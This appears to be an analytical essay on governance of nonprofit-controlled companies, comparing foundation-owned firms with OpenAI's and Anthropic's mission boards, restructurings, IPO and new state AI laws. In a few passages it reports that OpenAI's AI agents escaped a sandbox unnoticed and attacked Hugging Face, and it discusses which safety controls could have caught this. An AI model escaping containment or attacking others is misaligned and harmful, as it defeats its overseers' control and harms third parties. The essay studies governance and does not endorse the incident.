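Other studies have found roughly similar results. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. Keeping managers longer could reflect patience or lax supervision, though the companies' longer survival makes lax supervision less worrying. A comparison of German companies found that foundation-owned ones did slightly worse financially than matched family firms. Together, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a company will decline unless its investors can dismiss its leaders, though they don't show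 that foundations are better owners.

### Earning money for a charity or carrying out its purpose

Eldar and Ørberg think that writers on nonprofit control have confused two kinds of company. A charity may own an "income-generating" company, such as Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Bosch or Hershey, to spend the profits on its purpose. These companies have no social mission themselves. A charity may also control a "socially oriented" company so that the business itself carries out the charity's purpose. Eldar and Ørberg put Mozilla, Anthropic, and OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring in this group. Patagonia belongs in both, because its trust requires it to make clothes in an environmentally careful way and its profits pay for conservation.

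When a charitable foundation owns a company to fund its work, the company may keep its profits, or the foundation may hoard them. In Denmark, a government survey found that 64.4% of foundations that owned businesses gave nothing away in 1982. A law passed in 1984 and an active regulator largely solved that problem. The regulator checks on foundation boards, which may choose their own members. In one later case, it insisted that a foundation use its power as sole shareholder to get more from a company that was paying out only 6% of its surplus.

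A socially oriented company risks pursuing profit and neglecting its purpose. Eldar and Ørberg think outside investors make this more likely, and OpenAI is their main example. They say the board dismissed Sam Altman because it objected to his commercial strategy, though the directors' later testimony hardly supports this. Their point about Microsoft's influence doesn't depend on why the board dismissed him, since the board gave way regardless.

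In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) offer a competing theory that covers both kinds of company. They argue that a strong purpose can do some of what shareholders usually do, partly by motivating employees. If so, people should accept lower pay to work for such a company. Schröder and Thomsen did find lower labour costs per employee at foundation-owned companies, although earlier Danish research had found higher wages. OpenAI could hardly rely on this effect after paying its staff in shares.

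Eldar and Ørberg doubt that purpose explains much at a company such as IKEA or Carlsberg. On the jobs website Glassdoor, employees gave Carlsberg 3.7 out of 5 and its investor-friendly rival Heineken 4.3. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports some contrary evidence from a study of 28 countries, in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. But critics have long complained that these ratings are inconsistent, and a company with a good rating may not have given up any profit to get it.

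### Is it fair to set Hershey and Novo Nordisk aside?

Fried and Reiter use much the same distinction to explain why investors in OpenAI should not be reassured by Hershey or Novo Nordisk. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep the school funded, and would breach it by choosing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Novo Nordisk's foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and support medical research and other good causes, most of which requires dividends. The OpenAI Foundation's mission includes no duty to make money for investors and may require the company to abandon something profitable.

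The distinction is principled because it rests on legal duties and because Fried and Reiter could have drawn it before any crisis. Citing Novo Nordisk's success to reassure an investor in OpenAI would be a bad argument.

But the distinction weakens the accountability reading in another way. Investors can't dismiss the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board any more than they could dismiss OpenAI's. If Novo Nordisk's investors are reasonably safe because the foundation's board does its legal duty, and that duty happens to suit them, then the danger to OpenAI's investors would come mainly from what its directors are supposed to do. Letting investors choose the directors would reduce that danger, but it would do so by giving up the mission. That is a much less attractive proposal than making the directors more accountable.

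Hershey also fits the "aligned" group less neatly than Fried and Reiter suggest. They acknowledge in a footnote that the trust's interests may not completely match other shareholders' interests, but they expect only minor conflicts. By Klick and Sitkoff's estimate, cancelling the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion, of which about $1.85 billion fell on shareholders other than the trust. The school was worse off too. This looks a lot like Fried and Reiter's "double trouble", except that the attorney general forced the result on the trustees. OpenAI's investors lost nothing comparable in 2023.

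A milder conflict exists at Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation's control discourages takeover bids, and such a bid nearly brought Hershey's shareholders a 25% gain. When Novo Nordisk's foundation refused to sell, it considered whether a sale would be good for the foundation. The company's other shareholders did very well as a result of the refusal, but the foundation did not have to consult them.

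OpenAI is also becoming harder to classify. Since October 2025 its foundation has owned 26% of the business, close to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 28%, and has promised to fund work on health and on resilience to AI. Eldar and Ørberg think the restructuring moved OpenAI towards the income-generating model. Fried and Reiter think the severe conflict remains, because the company's charter still requires directors to put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security. If Eldar and Ørberg are right, OpenAI's structure is now less of a risk to investors but also less of a restraint on the company.

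### Other companies that might belong in the class

Fried and Reiter count only OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's as companies with mission guardians. Eldar and Ørberg mention three others that look like candidates:

- Triodos Bank, a Dutch bank that lends to environmental and social projects. A foundation holds all the voting shares, and investors hold certificates that give them a financial interest.
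- Cafédirect, a British company that sells fair-trade coffee and tea. A nonprofit holds a special share with a veto over changes that would compromise its mission.
- Better Society Capital, which finances British charities and social enterprises. A trust has 80% of the votes, and four large banks are among the other shareholders. The company can pay out no more than half its accumulated profits.

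Each has outside investors and a purpose that costs money. A bank that refuses loans to polluters gives up profit, and so does a coffee company that pays poor farmers more than it has to.

Fried and Reiter could object that they count only investors who buy mainly for financial return, whereas someone who puts savings into an ethical bank may well want to support its work. That is fair, but they count OpenAI's early investors even though the company warned them to treat their money as a donation. A stronger objection is that Cafédirect's guardian can block certain changes but doesn't run the company. Whether a firm falls under the theory also depends on who appoints the people in control, since the theory is about guardians who choose themselves.

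Adding these companies would change the crisis rate a great deal without making it much more informative. Two crises among three companies could become anything from two in six to five in six, depending on how investors in the added companies have fared and what counts as a crisis. Even a terrible mistake by the board of a fair-trade coffee company would be a poor guide to what happens when a board tries to stop a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from releasing a product.

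Around a hundred listed companies are under nonprofit control if the comparison includes companies like Hershey and Novo Nordisk, and as a group they seem to perform respectably. Excluding companies of that kind leaves only a handful, too few for any statistical analysis.

### What profits cannot measure

The studies measure success by profits and share prices, so even a much larger sample would not settle whether a mission board can do what OpenAI's was meant to do. If a board prevented a serious accident by cancelling a lucrative AI model, return on assets would fall and nobody would see the accident it had prevented. That board would count as a failure by the standard that makes Novo Nordisk's foundation look good, while a board that always gave in to investors would score well.

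Some missions are easier to check than others. Greyston Bakery in New York, which a nonprofit owns, exists partly to employ people who struggle to find work, and anyone can count how many it hires. Eldar and Ørberg accept that nobody can certify responsible AI in the same way. They suggest making such nonprofits report how the business serves their purpose and letting a public authority remove a board that persistently neglects it, though officials would still have to decide what responsible AI is.

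DNV in Norway and Lloyd's Register in Britain probably come closest to having a safety mission with a long record. Foundations own both companies outright, and both inspect and certify ships and energy equipment, often to higher standards than the law requires. They show that a company under nonprofit control can support itself through safety work. But neither has outside investors, and their customers are paying for strict inspections. OpenAI's customers mostly pay for more capable AI, so a board that slowed the company down would disappoint customers as well as investors.

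## What companies, investors and regulators did next

The decisions that companies, investors and regulators made in the three years to late 2026 can test the two readings of the crisis. If Fried and Reiter are right about the danger to investors, we should see investors demanding votes, paying less for shares without them, or staying away, and founders no longer creating mission boards. If the self-regulation reading is right, we should see companies and their backers weakening mission boards unless someone outside prevents it, and governments eventually writing the rules.

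Both readings predict that companies will try to weaken their guardians, so such an attempt is weak evidence for either. It is more useful to know what investors did when an attempt failed, and who gained any power the guardians lost.

### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI published *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. The charity would receive shares in the new company and fund work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said investors wanted conventional shares before they would invest as much as it now needed.

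In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, on terms that could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, not to oppose the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The two officials kept pressing the company about safety while they reviewed the revised plan. In September they wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said its safeguards had not worked.

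OpenAI abandoned the main part of its plan while $20 billion depended on a restructuring. It would hardly have done so if the attorneys general had been satisfied, although it presented the change as its own decision and also credited civic leaders it had consulted. Fried and Reiter suspected that the attorneys general might lack the will or the means to police OpenAI, but in this case they had enough of both.

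SoftBank completed its full investment in OpenAI in December 2025, two months after a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares but left the charity in charge of the board. That counts against the idea that serious investors will refuse to fund a company with a mission-driven board. But SoftBank may simply have judged that OpenAI's new directors were too timid to repeat the events of 2023.

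### What the attorneys general secured

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but controls the board through a separate special share. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with Bonta, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Other shareholders have a limited right to remove directors, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

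The company's directors must balance the mission against profit and other interests on most questions, but may consider only the mission on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

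In 2023 the directors had few ways to act on a safety concern short of dismissing the chief executive. The committee can now stop a single product without dismissing him, which staff might accept more readily. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants.

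Fried and Reiter write that investors remain at risk of another crisis. They say OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 but found this difficult because it had begun as a charity supervised by two states. Investors still cannot replace the people who appoint the board.

Bracy and Aguilar (2026), two campaigners for public control of OpenAI, give investors much the same warning in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. The Foundation now loses 26 cents of every dollar of profit the company gives up. If it sold its shares, it would lose nothing, and its directors would be very close to the "agents without principals" whom Fried and Reiter fear. Bracy and Aguilar add that the Foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions",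 a term that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define.

Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, represents more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. It asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, to make OpenAI fully disclose these risks before it sells shares to the public. Bracy and Aguilar have a tactical reason to stress the danger to shareholders, since they also want the SEC to pause the sale or attach conditions to it. But their description of the Foundation's legal power matches Fried and Reiter's.

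### Two boards with nearly the same members

Critics who think the Foundation's control is too weak focus on its directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published about a year after the settlement, graded the company on how well it had kept its promises. According to the report card, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

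The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add a director who served only the charity, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. He also sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In July, OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

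In appointing Christiano to its board, OpenAI chose the kind of director whom investors had blamed for the 2023 crisis. Unlike Vinod Khosla, Christiano thinks there is a meaningful risk that people will permanently lose control of AI very soon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

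Christiano cannot do much alone, since even with Kolter he is four votes short of a majority on the Foundation's board. The *Report Card* suggests that OpenAI may have appointed him for public relations, because the appointment came just over a month after news broke that its models had escaped a sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That may be right, but his vote counts the same whatever the motive. Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

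The overlap between the charity and company boards is a weaker objection than it first seems. In 2023 one board ran both the charity and the business, and it still dismissed the chief executive. Directors who sit on both boards also learn things about the company that a separate charity board might never hear, and OpenAI's old directors suffered badly from a lack of information.

The present directors have a harder job than the old ones. As directors of the Foundation they must put its mission first, but as directors of the company they must also weigh investors' returns on everything outside safety and security. They are free to consider profit once they decide that a question has nothing to do with safety, and Aprill thought it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Nine people hold both roles, and only two colleagues and the attorneys general are in an independent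 position to tell them when they have misjudged whether a question concerns safety.

Some directors also have money in companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held shares, according to the *Report Card*, which describes a pattern of self-dealing. These holdings undermine the idea that a director without a stake in OpenAI is financially disinterested, though they do not prove that OpenAI paid too much. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to scrutinise Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public.

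### Safeguards that respond to the wrong events

Even a fully independent board could be powerless if dangerous decisions never came before it. Goldblatt argues in the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the safeguards in OpenAI's new structure create real friction but fire "on the wrong triggers".

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt's first complaint is about OpenAI's legal form, the public benefit corporation. Delaware created it for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and its rules protect directors from shareholder objections when they give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI was a charity-controlled business that wanted to make room for profit, and the same rules now protect its directors when they give up some of the mission for profit. Delaware also lets companies shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and Goldblatt thinks this covers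 the decisions that somebody ought to police.

The rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues answers part of this complaint, because they have nothing to balance on those issues. It helps less with decisions that affect safety indirectly, such as how many researchers to hire or how fast to train the next model. None of these looks like a safety decision on its own, but together they may determine how safe the company is.

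His second complaint is that no set of corporate rules would catch the most serious dangers. He lists commercial pressure that never reaches a formal checkpoint, government demands that no company can resist, and executives who act without consulting anyone. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first part of this argument fairly well. OpenAI's agents escaped unnoticed from a sandbox before anyone had to decide on a release, so the power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The safety committee could have ordered tighter procedures beforehand, but only if it had known the existing ones were inadequate. The *Report Card* notes that outside watchdogs have questioned whether the Foundation gives the committee enough staff and resources.

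Goldblatt's test case is the February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic visibly resisted the government's demands and OpenAI did not, even though OpenAI had more elaborate mission controls. He attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

This comparison covers only two companies in one dispute, and companies can resist in private. Conviction and corporate form are also harder to separate than Goldblatt suggests. A chief executive can refuse a large customer only if the board lets him keep his job afterwards, and at Anthropic ordinary investors did not choose most of the board. That structure may have made the chief executive's convictions easier to act on, though it did not create them.

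### Anthropic's trust and its kill switch

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, Time reported in May 2024. Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, had deliberately set up their company differently. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter.

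Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Israel said gives its directors "a flexibility, not a mandate" to put safety ahead of profit. In 2023 the company created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust would choose one of the company's five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from that November. The directors it appoints also owe duties to shareholders, which was one reason for Israel's confidence. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, including Christiano. The trustees choose their own successors, as OpenAI's directors did.

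The kill switch lets a large enough majority of shareholders rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls it a "failsafe" in case the trust's design is flawed. The required majority grows over time because the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic did not publish the thresholds. Israel told Time that Amazon and Google, its biggest corporate investors, held non-voting shares, which would not count towards the majority. The company and some long-standing shareholders can also enforce the trust's terms, but the public cannot.

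Fried and Reiter say that the failures of guardians elsewhere can explain why Anthropic wanted such a switch. The switch cannot have been a response to OpenAI's crisis, because the forum's account appeared on 28 October 2023, three weeks before the dismissal. Ben & Jerry's might have been a warning, but the account describes a more general caution about a "modest experiment". Fried and Reiter also recognise that trustees whom investors can remove, though less dangerous to those investors, are more likely to do too little for the mission.

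The trust's majority on Anthropic's board has also been less secure than it sounds. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, breaking any tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The vacancy made it easier for him to win a vote, whereas OpenAI's vacancies in 2023 had made it easier for the board to dismiss Altman. The trust could have filled its empty seat, as OpenAI's board could have filled its own.

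### Who gained power when Anthropic went public

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give its seven founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the resulting structure. The trust still elects a majority of the directors, and the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on other general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

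According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and their combined holdings make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes.

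At the offer price of $83, a founder who kept a fifth of those shares would still own about $4 billion of stock. The founders will therefore have plenty of reason to protect the company, but public shareholders will not be able to outvote them. Anthropic tells buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

Public investors therefore cannot end the trust's control by themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive shares of their own that carry votes only on certain matters. If he is right, the power to end the trust's control has passed from outside investors to insiders.

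| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors? | The Foundation, all of them | The trust, four of seven; shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes, the other three |
| Who chooses the guardians? | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees |
| What share of the company do the guardians' bodies own? | 26% | Essentially nothing |
| Who can override the guardians? | No investor; the attorneys general can enforce the charity's duties | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

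This changes how a repeat of November 2023 would go at Anthropic. Directors chosen by the trust could still form a majority and dismiss Amodei. But while OpenAI's employees could defeat their board only by threatening to resign, Anthropic's might be able to do so through a formal vote with the founders. The trust would then be strong against outside investors but weak against the company's own leaders and staff, whose work it is supposed to check.

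Neither reading was a very good guide to what happened. Advocates of shareholder governance would expect investors to gain power from a crisis that frightened them, but at Anthropic investors gave it up. The self-regulation reading comes closer, since it implies that the people a company cannot do without will prevail over its guardians. But on that reading the profit motive is mostly to blame, and founders who are giving away four-fifths of their shares are not obviously seeking more money. Because the same share protects the mission from shareholders and the founders from the trust, they may want it for either reason.

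Fried and Reiter predicted in May 2026 that few companies would deliberately choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Five months later, Anthropic published a structure that comes close to that for public shareholders. This is a single exception, and the founders' share matters as much as the trust in that structure.

The trustees have changed as well. By October they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz calls the group a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". These trustees should reassure anyone who feared zealots, but they may find it harder to recognise when the company's engineers are wrong about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law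 at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### What investors paid for shares with so little power

In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because its directors had to balance profit against the good of humanity. The company planned to sell the shares for $70 to $78 each, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private sale in May.

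Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) raised $81.3 billion for the company and the other sellers, more than any previous IPO, including SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened the next morning at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

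Investors were willing to buy shares in a company whose board they could not choose. This is strong evidence against the claim that control by a mission-focused board makes a company impossible to finance. Ben Thompson had come close to implying that claim in his verdict on OpenAI.

The price is much weaker evidence that investors thought the trust was harmless. If they believed there was a 5% chance that the trustees would one day make the shares worthless, then shares worth $83 with that risk would have been worth about $87 without it, all else being equal. Nobody could detect a $4 difference in a stock that gained $14 on its first day. Nobody can observe what the same company would have sold for with an ordinary board, either, and buyers who wanted a share of a leading AI laboratory had few others to choose from.

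Investors have also grown used to giving up votes. In 2025, 41% of American companies going public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures that Lichtenberg took from Jay Ritter, a finance professor. Technology companies with more than one class had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class had lagged slightly. Founders with strong prospects can demand more votes, so the extra votes may not have caused the better returns. But investors who had seen these figures would have had little reason to insist on shareholder governance.

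The prospectus may also have understated the cost of the mission. Anthropic mentioned catastrophic and existential risks, but Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also found that Anthropic would not unilaterally slow frontier AI development. Investors who accepted this account would have expected the trust to cost them very little.

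### Rules that do not depend on a board

The self-regulation reading implies a need for laws that bind every company, whoever controls it. Three states have passed such laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
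| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws apply to Meta, xAI and OpenAI, whatever kind of board each company has. They also give outsiders information that OpenAI's own directors lacked in 2023. Lawmakers may not have been responding to OpenAI's crisis, since AI had become far more capable by the time they acted, which was reason enough to regulate it.

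The laws still restrain companies much less than Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley asked for. They mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and each company writes its own safety framework. California's law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. New York caps fines for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than a millionth of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

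The *Report Card* notes that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California's governor for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. But it points out that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. OpenAI might sincerely want rules that also bind its competitors, or it might prefer to help write rules that it expects anyway. By then, officials were also acting under older laws. California's attorney general was investigating the attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

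The attorneys general had much more power over OpenAI's structure than these laws give anyone over its competitors, but only because OpenAI started as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so if its founders and employees decided to end the trust's control, no official would have the same charity-law grounds to stop them. Israel also knew of no way for the public to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting their mission. The company still largely decides for itself whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on this.
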